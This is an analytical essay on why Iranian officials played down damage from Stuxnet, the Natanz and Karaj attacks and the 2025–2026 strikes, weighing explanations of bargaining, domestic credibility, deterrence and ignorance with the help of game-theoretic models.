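As president in 2010, Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with a limited number of centrifuges. In May 2021, after he had left office, he said that attackers had caused $10 billion in damage at Natanz, and blamed a "security gang" that spied on citizens instead of guarding the site. He gave no basis for the figure, and the two statements were about different attacks, so the contrast doesn't prove that he lied either time. But together with Mashregh's editorial, it suggests that Iranian politicians play down damage they might be blamed for and emphasize damage they can blame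 on a rival. This is better evidence of a domestic motive than the government's denials alone, which could equally have been meant to help its bargaining position.

### Criticism in 2010 and 2020

There is little sign of a similar public dispute in 2010. The clearest contradiction of Salehi came from his own president. Rivals may have known too little about the centrifuges to challenge the official account, or newspapers may not have dared to print their doubts.

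In 2020 critics argued mainly about how the attackers had got in. They had less reason to dispute the size of the damage, because Kamalvandi had admitted within days that it was significant. Javad Karimi-Qoddousi, a hardline member of parliament, blamed IAEA inspectors. He said they had examined the building six times and gathered information for Israel, according to Middle East Eye's *Iranian press review* (2020). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2020) expected the explosion to make hardliners' reluctance to cooperate with inspectors look more justified. Rouhani's government therefore risked losing support for the nuclear deal even if it described the damage honestly.

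That summer, officials also played down incidents unrelated to enrichment. After an explosion at the Khojir missile plant on 26 June 2020, the defense ministry said that gas tanks had leaked at Parchin, a different military site. Satellite images showed that the blast was at Khojir, according to USIP's Iran Primer. The ministry may have feared embarrassment, though ordinary military secrecy could also explain the false location. It can't have been trying to protect Iran's position on centrifuges. The government said nearly all of that summer's other fires and explosions were accidents, and many probably were.

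*What's behind the wave of mysterious incidents in Iran?* (Sexton and Vatanka, 2020) suggests that officials were saving face by not admitting "yet another humiliating penetration" by foreign intelligence services. It also raises the concern that belief in large-scale infiltration could encourage defections from the Iranian state. But it suggests that the denials had made the public more suspicious of foreign involvement. If so, minimizing the incidents made the government's credibility problem worse.

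### Secrecy and escalation

Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018), a book on covert intervention, gives the best-known account of how secrecy can limit retaliation. It asks why governments sometimes keep quiet about a rival's secret operations when exposing them would embarrass the rival. During the Korean War, for example, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones, and Washington knew but did not publicize it. Carson argues that exposure would have brought public demands for a wider war. War on the Rocks (2019) quotes him as saying that secrecy attracts democratic leaders "seeking to insulate themselves from hawkish reactions". Enemy governments may therefore both prefer silence, even when each knows what the other is doing.

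This theory fits Natanz only partly. Carson studied outside powers intervening in limited wars, whereas Iran was the direct target of sabotage. He also wrote that his theory "does not claim to be a 'master cause' of all secrecy in war", as quoted in Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*. The governments he studied mostly hid who was fighting rather than how much damage was done, but the amount of damage can also affect demands for revenge. On 23 July 2020, Iran's Foreign Ministry reserved the right to a "proportional and appropriate response" to attacks. If the response must be proportional, officials who describe less damage commit themselves to a smaller response.

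Iran's silence about the cause in 2020 fits Carson's argument better. According to the International Crisis Group, the Foreign Ministry said Iran would "react decisively" if "a regime or a government" was involved. Gholamreza Jalali, Iran's civil defense chief, promised retaliation if the cause was a cyberattack. After these threats, naming a foreign government would have required Iran to act or back down. The Supreme National Security Council said on 3 July that it knew the cause but would announce it at "the appropriate time", according to the National Iranian American Council (2020). Iran did not confirm sabotage until 6 September, when Kamalvandi also said the saboteurs had failed to damage current production.

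The delay spared Iran's leaders from having to carry out their threats for two months, though investigators may also have wanted time to find suspects. The attackers, too, seem to have wanted uncertainty about who was responsible. DFRLab's *What the Natanz explosion signaled to Iran's disinformation apparatus* (2020) argues that they used fictitious groups to make themselves harder to identify. The Iranian politician Motahari tweeted that the enemy did not accept responsibility "in order to avoid our revenge", according to Iran International's *MP Qoddusi*.

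This shared silence broke down in 2021. Israeli public radio took what it called the "unusual step" of claiming that Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, had played a central role in the attack, according to Iran International's *Iran Rattled By Attack On Nuclear Site, As Reactions Continue*. Iran could no longer easily pretend not to know who was responsible, although officials could still say the attack had done little harm.

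### A large crime and a small loss

Iranian officials called the 2021 attack nuclear terrorism, and Zarif said on state television that "we will take our revenge from the Zionists", as TimesLIVE's *Iran blames Israel for 'nuclear terrorism' at Natanz, vows revenge* (2021) reported. Presenting the attack as this serious is hard to reconcile with the idea that they minimized the damage to avoid demands for retaliation.

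Iran could call the attack a serious crime and still say it did little damage, because an attack can be criminal for the harm it risks. Zarif argued this in his letter to the UN Secretary-General, published by USIP's Iran Primer (2021). He called the attack a "grave war crime" because it could have released radioactive material, and said that the plant's staff had "averted what could have become a human and environmental catastrophe". He could therefore ask other governments to condemn Israel without saying how many centrifuges Iran had lost.

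Promising revenge can create pressure to carry it out, even in an authoritarian state. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, tested this with two survey experiments in China about territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that it did not carry out. Messages that linked restraint to future success or recalled past foreign injustice also raised approval.

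Iran's statements in April 2021 resemble the rhetoric that worked in those experiments. The Foreign Ministry promised revenge "in due time and place", without setting a deadline or naming a target. In his letter, Zarif recalled Stuxnet and the killing of Iranian scientists. He also asked Iranians not to fall into Israel's "insidious trap" by reacting, and said that the attack would strengthen Iran in the talks. But evidence from Chinese citizens is only a rough guide to Iran, where much of the visible pressure came from rival politicians and media close to the Guards, both of which had their own reasons to remain dissatisfied.

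Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with the Guards, demanded on 12 April that Rouhani leave the Vienna talks and warned against letting such attacks be "costless". Two days later Rouhani said Iran had already retaliated. According to JNS's *Iranian president*, he told the attackers, "We already cut off both your hands," one by activating IR-6 centrifuges and the other by enriching to 60 percent. Araghchi said Iran needed the 60 percent material to produce medical isotopes, an explanation better suited to the diplomats he was meeting in Vienna.

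Rouhani's answer let Iran claim revenge without attacking Israel or leaving the talks. That claim was easier to believe if the damage was small, since announcing new centrifuges would have looked like a weak response to losing half the plant. The talk of terrorism and revenge probably raised the pressure to respond, while the new enrichment level and the claims of minor damage let the government say it had responded enough.

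Iran returned to the talks on 15 April, but this is weak evidence that the message worked. Rouhani said that Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had set the framework for negotiations, and Khamenei's support may have mattered more than public opinion. Iran could also have retaliated covertly.

The wish to avoid retaliating explains Iran's behavior better in 2020 than in 2021. Salehi called the blackout of 11 April 2021 terrorism on the first day. If avoiding retaliation had been the government's main concern, officials could have kept calling it an accident while they investigated. Press reports blaming Israel would have made this awkward, but officials had withheld the cause of the 2020 incident for two months despite similar reports that July.

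## Deterrence and denying the attacker a damage assessment

Whoever sabotaged Natanz could read Iran's statements about the damage and had to decide whether to attack again. Iranian officials who played down the loss may have been trying to influence that decision. They could hope to persuade the attackers that sabotage doesn't work, to hide which weakness the attack had exploited, or to leave the attackers unsure what had survived. Each aim requires the attackers to believe something different, and sometimes a damaged state would do better to exaggerate its losses.

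### What the attackers would have to believe

To persuade attackers that sabotage doesn't work, Iran has to convince them that the last attack did little and that the next one would do no better. Denying the damage addresses only the last attack, and attackers who hear that the centrifuges survived may decide to use a bigger bomb. Ahmadinejad addressed both points in November 2010, when he said the problems were over and the attackers would not be able to cause them again. Abbasi also did so in 2021, when he credited precautions with saving the centrifuges at Fordow.

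Officials can also admit that sabotage did damage but call it pointless, as Zarif did in April 2021 when he promised to replace broken machines with better ones. Press TV's *Iran says attacks cannot destroy nuclear science* (2026) reported a similar argument from Kamalvandi in September 2026, after two rounds of open bombing. On the same day, the Iranian state broadcaster ran an opinion piece, *Iran’s nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026), which granted that the bombing may have damaged nuclear facilities but argued that scientific knowledge would survive. Attackers can't use satellite images of ruined buildings to disprove these claims about Iran's ability to recover.

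Attackers returned to Natanz in 2020, 2021, 2025 and 2026, so playing down the damage evidently didn't deter them for long. It may still have delayed or prevented some attacks, but that is hard to confirm because operations that a government calls off rarely become public.

Attackers already know which weakness they targeted, so Iran can only hide whether their method worked. Stuxnet's makers had tried several ways of breaking centrifuges and would have wanted to know which worked best. After the 2021 blackout, an attacker would have found it useful to know that cutting the emergency power supply along with the main one could wreck spinning centrifuges.

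Officials can conceal the weakness an attack exploited by staying silent about how the damage happened. A false account of the losses helps only if it makes the attackers think their method failed. Iranian politicians gave away details in 2021, when Abbasi described the damage to the battery cable and Zakani said where saboteurs had hidden the explosives. Secrecy also stops being useful once Iran repairs the weakness. According to a newspaper account of Barzashka's research, quoted by Datamation, Stuxnet exposed vulnerabilities that Iran would otherwise have missed.

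Iran can keep attackers unsure what survived even if they believe nothing its officials say, as long as they can't find out for themselves. Military planners use a damage assessment, an estimate of what an attack destroyed, to decide whether to strike again and where to aim. Without one, they may waste a second attack on machines that are already broken or miss the ones that still work. Iran can withhold the information they need by keeping inspectors away, as it did for a time in April 2021, but a spokesman's denial adds little, for the reasons Fearon gave.

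### When a denial invites another attack

A denial can backfire if it convinces the attackers that much of the program survived. Suppose they value destroying the rest of it at 100 and put the downside of a new attack, including the risk of retaliation, at 20. They strike again if the chance that much of the program survives, times the chance that a new attack would destroy it, times 100, is more than 20. The numbers below are invented.

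| What the attackers think after the first attack | Chance that much survives | Chance that a new attack would destroy it | Expected gain | Strike again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They can't tell how well it went | 50% | 50% | 25 | Yes |
| It failed, and others would too | 90% | 20% | 18 | No |
| It failed through bad luck | 90% | 40% | 36 | Yes |
| It crippled the program | 10% | 50% | 5 | No |
| Something survives, but they don't know where | 50% | 30% | 15 | No |

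A successful denial makes the attackers think more of the program survives and trust their methods less. If they become 90 percent sure that much of the program survives, the denial prevents another attack only if they also think their chance of destroying it is below about 22 percent. Otherwise, Iran would have been safer saying nothing. In this example, Iran would be safest if the attackers thought they had crippled the program.

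Barzashka thought that Iran had benefited from such a misunderstanding after Stuxnet. Datamation quotes her as writing that Iran increased its weapons potential "while the world thought its nuclear programme had been set back". Infosecurity Magazine quotes her as saying that this belief left Iran "to progress quietly". If she was right, Salehi's denial in November 2010 worked against Iran's interests to the extent that foreign governments believed it.

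But the IAEA kept publishing figures for Iran's enriched uranium. According to the Cato Institute article, the low-enriched stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Foreign governments that believed Iran had suffered a large setback could check that belief against the inspectors' figures every quarter. The six powers also kept demanding that Iran suspend enrichment, so there is little sign that the supposed setback made them relax. Barzashka explained how Iran could have gained from exaggerated estimates of the damage, but she had no direct evidence that a government called off an attack or eased its pressure because of them.

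### Pretending to be weak

In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2010) explained formally why a strong state might choose to look weak. His main example is China's entry into the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, China secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea, hiding men and equipment during the day. In late November, American commanders still thought there were no more than about 70,000. China might have deterred the American advance by showing its army, but it kept the army hidden and drove the Americans back with a surprise attack.

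In Slantchev's model, a state that may be weak or strong makes a demand, and its opponent either accepts or fights. Before fighting, the opponent can mobilize extra forces, which is worthwhile only against a strong state. The strong state therefore wants to look strong while it bargains and weak if war breaks out.

Suppose that a strong state would win a war 60 percent of the time against an unprepared opponent and 40 percent against a prepared one. A weak state would win 30 or 25 percent of the time. The prize is worth 1, fighting costs each side 0.1, and mobilizing costs the opponent another 0.1. If the opponent puts the chance that the state is strong at q, mobilizing is worth the expense when

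0.2q + 0.05(1 − q) > 0.1,

so it mobilizes when q is more than one third.

A strong state can reveal itself by demanding 0.6. The opponent then gives in two thirds of the time and fights with extra forces the other third, so the strong state gets 0.5 on average. It does equally well by demanding 0.5, as a weak state would, because the opponent accepts that demand. If the opponent initially thinks that weak and strong are equally likely, the model predicts that a strong state will pretend to be weak half the time.

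With these numbers, pretending to be weak avoids a war. But if the strong state would rather fight even a prepared opponent than settle for the modest demand, it makes that demand only because the opponent might refuse and go to war unprepared.

Slantchev also found that a strong state pretends to be weak less often when it would gain more from the deception. If its chance of beating an unprepared opponent rises from 60 to 70 percent, it pretends only a quarter of the time. The opponent then has more to lose from being fooled, so it mobilizes once it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the state is strong.

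This result is relevant to Natanz, although Slantchev's strong state hopes to fight an unprepared enemy, whereas Iran after an attack would mostly prefer to avoid a fight. Attackers who think a few hundred surviving centrifuges could lead to a bomb have a lot to lose from being fooled, so they may strike again on slight suspicion. In that case, pretending to be crippled would protect Iran least when it had the most surviving capacity to hide.

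A state can choose to reveal some of what survives an attack. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, studied secret military capabilities in long peacetime rivalries. A state gets no political benefit from a capability it keeps secret, but revealing it gives rivals a chance to counter it. They concluded that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated or if they doubt that the rival could counter it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, presents this as a challenge to earlier scholarship on such secrets.

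By this reasoning, Iran should boast about its scientists' knowledge, which many people share and bombs can't easily destroy, but keep quiet about where its surviving centrifuges and uranium are, because an attacker who finds out can bomb them. Iran has done roughly this since 2025, although Green and Long studied peacetime and Iran has been at war for much of 2026.

Iran also has legal and financial reasons to stress its losses. According to Al-Manar (2026), an outlet affiliated with Hezbollah, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said Iran was taking legal action at the International Court of Justice over the attacks on its nuclear facilities. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a Savage Minds newsletter article, says Iran also wants war reparations. An official who says the bombs missed the centrifuges weakens both claims.

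### Iran's statements after June 2025

The bombing of 2025 and 2026 is a better test of these arguments than the earlier sabotage because the attackers were known and talked openly about striking again. Israel began a 12-day campaign on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined it. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating in Iran.

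Araghchi was vague about the enriched uranium. According to *伊朗议员：美国袭击未损毁离心机及浓缩铀* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, he said in early November 2025 that Tehran didn't know how much of its 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent had survived. In March 2026 he added that Iran had no plan to dig it out of the rubble. Sputnik notes that several media outlets had nevertheless reported that Iran had moved the uranium.

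Both statements would suit a state that wanted its enemies to think there was nothing worth bombing. They may also have been true, since material under a collapsed tunnel is hard to count and Iranian crews digging for it would have risked drawing another strike.

The uranium matters more to this kind of secrecy than the centrifuges. Iran had about 440 kilograms of it when the bombing began. That could be enough for up to 10 bombs after further enrichment, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). A few hundred kilograms are much easier to move and hide than a hall of centrifuges, and satellites can't measure how much uranium is stored in a tunnel.

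### The second war

American intelligence officials seem to have believed that Iran's enrichment program was crippled. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, said in written testimony to Congress in 2026 that the June strikes had "obliterated" the program and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it. If appearing crippled protects a state from attack, Iran should have been fairly safe.

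Instead, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and their opening strikes killed Khamenei. Trump said he had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that Iran could protect itself by appearing crippled. It isn't conclusive, because Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave other reasons for the war, including Iran's missiles and drones and an expected Israeli attack. If those reasons were decisive, the number of working centrifuges may have had little effect on the decision to attack.

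Early in the new war, the IAEA identified damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz. JNS's *IAEA detects fresh damage to Iran’s Natanz nuclear facility* quotes the agency as finding no additional impact on the plant itself, "which was severely damaged in the June conflict". A day earlier, Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had seen no indication that the new war had damaged any nuclear site. The agency corrected itself quickly because satellites can photograph entrances. Satellite images can't show which centrifuges still work underground, and inspectors had not been inside since June 2025.

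Adelson (2026), in *דיווח*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, less than two kilometers from Natanz, after the June 2025 war. In July, some Israelis worried that they had not bombed the nuclear program enough and still had work to do. A program that appears to have survived an attack risks another one. The estimate comes from one of the attackers, and no inspector has confirmed it.

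Grossi told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that the IAEA had identified no activity since June 2025 to repair or reconstruct any of the damaged facilities. This is consistent with the Israeli estimate, because moving intact centrifuges into another mountain would not count as rebuilding a bombed hall. Grossi also said the agency couldn't verify the status of the 440 kilograms of uranium, so Iran could have kept important material without repairing anything.

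The following month, Esmail Kowsari, a member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, claimed that the strikes had destroyed buildings above ground but had harmed neither the centrifuges nor the uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to International Business Times' *Iran Won't Budge on Keeping Its Uranium in the Country* (2026). His claim conflicts with the IAEA's finding of severe damage to the underground plant and goes well beyond Araghchi's statement that Tehran didn't know how much uranium had survived.

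Some centrifuges may well have survived, as the Israeli estimate implies, but Kowsari claimed without offering evidence that none had been damaged. His claim was a risky message to attackers because Trump had repeatedly said that he was considering new strikes after the November elections, though by 9 November he had reportedly called them highly unlikely. In the numerical example, Kowsari's claim raised the chance that much of the program survives but gave the attackers no reason to think that another strike would fail. He may have been addressing Iranians, or speaking without the government's approval.

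The attackers' side is uncertain about what survived. Ephraim Asculai, who worked for Israel's atomic energy commission for more than four decades, said in Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan* that the lack of inspections made it hard to assess the Isfahan complex or the pace of reconstruction. He thought the military damage might delay Iran by only another two or three years.

Avner Vilan, a former senior Israeli defense official, doubted that anyone could monitor everything at Isfahan from the air. He said in *Where did another enrichment site in Iran come from?* that he was surprised to learn that Iran had declared an additional enrichment plant there the day before the 2025 bombing began. He considered the uncertainty dangerous and called for Israel to reassess its strategy. Such uncertainty may stop Israel from aiming well, but it also gives people like Vilan a reason to support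 another attack.

### Why Iran keeps inspectors out

Gharibabadi came closest to saying that Iran wants to deny its attackers a damage assessment. In a televised interview on 15 November 2026, he suggested that the IAEA's request to visit bombed sites was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry", according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN inspectors not allowed to visit damaged nuclear sites*.

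There is no public evidence that this was the agency's aim, and it has its own reason to visit, since it has to account for 440 kilograms of near-weapons-grade uranium. But Gharibabadi could be right about the effect. Inspectors who entered the halls would learn how far the damage reached and how many cascades were still standing. The IAEA reports to a board of 35 countries that includes the United States, so American planners would learn this too and could use it to judge whether the same bombs would work against deeper sites.

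In the same interview, Gharibabadi also said that Iran would refuse access until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met. Other officials have given further reasons:

- **Procedure.** On 26 August 2026 Eslami, the AEOI's head, said that inspectors couldn't visit until there was an approved protocol for sites attacked in war, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). Esmail Baghaei, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, repeated this argument in November.
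- **Condemnation.** On 29 November Eslami said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks, as Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) reported.
- **Targeting.** Iran's mission in Vienna argued on 18 November that attackers could use inspectors' information to choose targets, according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a hostile editorial.

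These reasons don't fit together well. If inspectors' findings could guide American bombs, they would be just as useful after the IAEA had condemned the strikes. Iran could negotiate the missing protocol, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board in November that no technical reason prevented access. Ending the war would reduce the risk of targeting, so that condition fits a security motive better. But the conditions that Savage Minds lists for nuclear talks with Washington, such as an end to the naval blockade and the release of frozen assets, suggest that Iran may also be withholding access to use in bargaining.

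Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, and Murphy reports that the last quarter's only inspections were at that undamaged site. Iran may want to hide damage elsewhere, but the pattern also fits its stated objection to visits without a protocol for damaged sites.

Procedure is a weaker explanation for Iran's failure to declare details of the new plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), the agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, and Iran has not let it see the design plans. Iran could share those plans without a protocol for inspecting bombed sites. It may be refusing because it fears helping an attacker or because it wants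 to conceal uranium or centrifuges. Either way, Iran is hiding what it may still have at least as much as the damage.

Outsiders can therefore infer little about the extent of the damage from Iran's refusal, even though silence can sometimes be a sign of weakness. Iran would have reason to refuse whether the halls were wrecked or some of the centrifuges still worked.

Refusing inspections has had serious consequences for Iran. In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report it to the Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Savage Minds. A government that accepts this must expect to gain something from keeping inspectors out, so the refusal is better evidence of a motive than a spokesman's denial.

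That summer, it briefly seemed that inspections might resume. On 22 June Vice President JD Vance said that Iran would let inspectors return, but the next day Baghaei said there were no plans for them to visit the bombed sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect* (2026). A day later Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported Grossi's assurance that inspections would go ahead. Inspections had not resumed at the bombed enrichment plants by the start of December.

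Eslami said on 29 November that Iran had no objection to readmitting inspectors everywhere, as before the war, and that the suspension was a wartime security measure unrelated to secrecy. According to JNS, he also said that Iran had built its sites underground to protect them, not to hide its activities. But in a war, protecting a site can require secrecy about its condition. The Jewish Press replied in its 2 December editorial that transparency is the surest protection against attack. Iran's leaders have some reason to doubt this, since the bombing in June 2025 began on the day inspectors were due at Isfahan.

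## Ignorance as a rival explanation, and how the explanations compare

Bargaining, credibility at home and deterrence can explain a false statement only if the speaker knew it was false. Officials may have to speak after an attack before anyone has examined the machines, and Stuxnet hid what it was doing from the people who ran them. An official can therefore understate the damage without knowing it. Ignorance explains some of Iran's statements much better than others.

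### Confusion at Natanz before 2010

The fullest account of Iran's confusion comes from the attackers' side. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) relied on anonymous American, European and Israeli officials. They said that when centrifuges began failing in 2008, intercepted communications showed that the Iranians were mystified. No two attacks were exactly alike, and the attackers hoped Iran would blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. When a few machines failed, Iran shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage, and it removed centrifuges that had seemed to work well. One official said Iran had fired people. Word also spread at the IAEA that the Iranians no longer trusted their instruments and had posted staff in the plant to radio back what they saw.

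The shutdowns are the best supported of these claims. Inspectors' counts show cascades in module A26 going out of use during 2009, and the Institute for Science and International Security also thought Iran had idled cascades as a precaution. The claim about dismissals rests on one anonymous official, and people who took part in the operation had reason to make it sound clever. Sanger's sources also say the attack temporarily knocked out nearly 1,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010. According to the IAEA's counts, the mass disconnections happened the previous winter, though the counts could have missed a short stoppage.

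*Stuxnet, Digital Weapons, and Countdown to Zero Day* (Ryssdal, 2014), which excerpts Zetter's book on Stuxnet, describes workers lining up failed centrifuges by the door of the hall so that inspectors could check them for nuclear material. By January 2010 the inspectors could see that Iran was removing machines unusually fast, but they had no right to ask why. According to another extract from the book, *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, the cause apparently mystified the Iranian technicians as much as it did the inspectors.

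This confusion explains Iran's silence better than it explains Iran's denials. Officials played down Stuxnet between September and November 2010, when outside researchers had been studying it for months. That December, Albright and colleagues wrote that it was unclear when Iran had learned that the plant could be under cyberattack (reprinted in D’Ascanio, 2015, *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*). Salehi, at least, knew about the virus by 23 November, when he said it had arrived in mid-2009. He may not have been able to tell which centrifuges it had broken, since IR-1s often fail anyway, but he said without qualification that Iran had stopped the virus before it did any harm.

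### The first days after an explosion

Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for the denial of 11 April 2021. The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021) suggests that Iran may have changed its story because technicians can't see a broken rotor until they remove the casing. According to the International Crisis Group, Salehi said the day after the blackout that some machines had gone offline and others "need to be re-examined", which suggests that his engineers were still checking.

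In the same article, Albright told The Intercept that breaking centrifuges would be audible "all through the plant". If so, the operators probably knew within minutes that they were losing machines, though not how many. Kamalvandi may not have spoken to them before he said on Sunday that there was no damage. By Monday he had visited the site and admitted some damage. Ignorance can explain why his first statement was wrong, but not why he made a definite claim instead of saying he didn't know yet.

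In July 2020 officials had less excuse for ignorance. Salehi and Kamalvandi both rushed to Natanz after the fire, according to the Associated Press' *Analysts* (2020). Kamalvandi later told IRNA that the first priorities had been to check for casualties, find the cause and plan the rebuilding (*AEOI Spox*, 2020). Those priorities could explain why he took three days to call the losses significant, but not why he called the building an industrial shed under construction, since his own organization had opened it as a centrifuge assembly center two years earlier.

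The Iran Times (2020) thought that Iran had also chosen its photographs to hide damage. They showed the building from the northeast, while satellite images showed the worst damage at the northwest corner. But the photographs also showed a sprawling two-story structure with doors blown outward. This contradicted the official story of a fire in a shed, so they were a poor choice if the aim was to deceive.

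Spokesmen also relied on the security services to tell them the cause. On the day of the explosion, an unnamed security official said there was no evidence of sabotage, according to EA WorldView (2020). Iran International reported that Kamalvandi said security officials knew the cause but would "rather not talk about it". Kamalvandi may not have known the cause himself. In the translation printed by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he called the event an "accident", and he could have believed it was one.

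Leaders can be ignorant because their subordinates are dishonest. *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis, 2021) models a state whose leaders decide whether to enter a conflict while government agencies influence what those leaders know about the state's strength. If managers at Natanz feared blame and reported too few broken machines, Salehi could have repeated their figure in good faith, but fear of blame would still have caused the error.

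Changing an account isn't in itself a sign of bad faith. Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020), in *Update on Assessing the Detonation at the Natanz Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center*, revised their analysis a day after publishing it, and blamed a shortage of sharp images as well as Iranian secrecy. But honest errors should sometimes overstate the damage, and Iran's first accounts of Stuxnet, the 2020 explosion, the 2021 blackout and the Karaj attack all understated it. If errors in either direction were equally likely, that would happen by chance one time in 16. The real chance is higher, because engineers tend to find more damage as they look, and because people remember the cases where a government had to admit more. The pattern is therefore only modest evidence that Iran understated the damage deliberately.

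### Sabotage that attacks confidence

Vićić and colleagues model a deeper kind of ignorance, in which a state misjudges its own competence. An attacker wants a target state to abandon a program. Secret sabotage takes more resources for an unskilled attacker than for a skilled one, and the target doesn't know which kind it faces. The target also doesn't know the program's true chance of success, b, and sees only a signal, θ. This signal equals b without sabotage and b/(1 + γ) with it, where γ measures how much the attack distorts the signal.

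The target sees this signal and any threat of sanctions, then chooses whether to persist. Giving up is worth zero. Persisting is worth the chance of success times V, the value of the program, minus S, the harm from sanctions. The main result concerns a situation in which both kinds of attacker threaten sanctions but only the skilled one finds sabotage worth the expense. If p is the probability that the attacker is unskilled, the target gives up when its signal is below

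θ̄ = S / (V[p + (1 − p)(1 + γ)]).

Suppose again that V is 1 and S is 0.3, which puts the threshold at 30 percent if sabotage is impossible, and that sabotage halves the signal, so γ is 1. Once sabotage is possible, the point at which it gives up depends on how likely it thinks sabotage is:

| Target's suspicion of sabotage | With sabotage, gives up if true chance is below | Without sabotage, gives up if true chance is below |
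|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 90% | 32% | 16% |

Sabotage works less well as the target grows more suspicious. An attacker that can't carry out sabotage does worse if the target thinks it can, because the target then discounts genuine bad news. (The paper prints the inequality for this point backwards, but the conclusion follows from its formula.) When the target is almost certain of sabotage, a skilled attacker gains almost nothing from it but can't easily stop, because the target would keep correcting for a distortion that was no longer there and would think its program twice as promising as it was.

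The formula also assumes that a poor signal doesn't make the target more suspicious, although such a signal is evidence of sabotage. If all true chances of success were equally likely at the start, a target that thought sabotage 50 percent likely should raise that to 67 percent after any signal below one half. A sabotaged target would then give up when its true chance of success was below 36 percent instead of 40, so the deception still works, but less well than the paper calculates.

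The model is harder to apply to Natanz. Sabotage in the model does no physical damage, whereas Stuxnet probably broke many centrifuges. The target in the model can only persist or give up, and can't investigate as Iran did when it shut down whole cascades. If Sanger's sources are right that the Iranians were looking for sabotage, then Iran already suspected it to some degree, and the model would predict a smaller effect.

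The target in the model also makes no public statements, so the model describes what a confused government might believe, not what its spokesmen would say. It does suggest that Ahmadinejad could have been sincere when he said the problems were over, since a state that discovers sabotage learns that its engineers are better than they had seemed.

The paper's evidence that exposure made Iran more suspicious is mixed. It claims that Iran immediately accused Israel after the 2020 fire. But according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hints a cyber attack caused fire at nuclear facility*, the state news agency only raised the possibility of sabotage by enemies such as Israel and the United States, without directly accusing either. The paper's other case is North Korea, where Kim Jong-un reportedly ordered an inquiry into American sabotage after a failed missile test. He continued the program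 and celebrated his missile scientists, as the model would predict. But Vićić and colleagues concede that the American sabotage may never have happened.

### What each explanation predicts

If officials were ignorant of the damage, corrections should follow inspections of the machines. If they were protecting a bargaining position, corrections should come only after the other side has found out or the terms are settled. If they feared criticism at home, corrections should come only once the public knows anyway or officials can blame somebody else. If they wanted to keep attackers from assessing the damage, no detailed correction should appear while another attack is likely.

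An official who did not know how bad the damage was would have no reason to tell diplomats one thing and the public another. Officials who minimized the damage to help their bargaining position should have done so most in statements to foreign governments, and those with a domestic motive should have done so most in speeches and television interviews. The choice of audience is little help in testing for deterrence, because the attackers could read anything that Iran published.

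Contradictions between officials are more informative. Honest officials may disagree at first because only some have visited the damaged hall, but their accounts should converge as the engineers report. Politicians fighting over blame should divide along factional lines and stay divided. Bargaining and deterrence both work best when officials tell a single story, since one careless official can reveal the secret.

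Once outsiders publish evidence of damage, an honest government would probably check it and either accept it or answer with details. A bargaining government would probably stop denying the damage and promise a quick recovery. Officials worried about their standing at home may attack whoever repeats the evidence. A government that fears another strike would probably keep inspectors away and neither confirm nor correct the evidence.

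### The five episodes

| Episode | Before the correction | Main audience | Contradictions | Response to outside evidence | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Study of the code; IAEA report of a halt | Press | President and nuclear chief | Admitted damage, no number | Ignorance for the early silence; unclear for the denials |
| July 2020 | Site visits; outsiders identified the building | Iranian media | Accident or sabotage | Admitted damage, withheld cause | Credibility at home |
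| April 2021 | Site visit; press reports of heavy damage | Public and diplomats | Government and hardliners | Promised better machines | Ignorance at first, then credibility at home |
| Karaj | Satellite images; later an IAEA complaint | Public, then IAEA | June and October accounts | Conceded the visible damage first | Concealment, motive unclear |
| 2025–2026 | No clear correction | Attackers and IAEA | Araghchi and Kowsari | Refused inspections | Deterrence |

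Ignorance explains the Karaj case least well. Much of the workshop's roof was gone by 1 July 2021, so people at the site must have known by then that the attack had caused some damage. The government admitted damage only after satellite images appeared, and its nuclear chief called the damage severe only after the IAEA complained about access.

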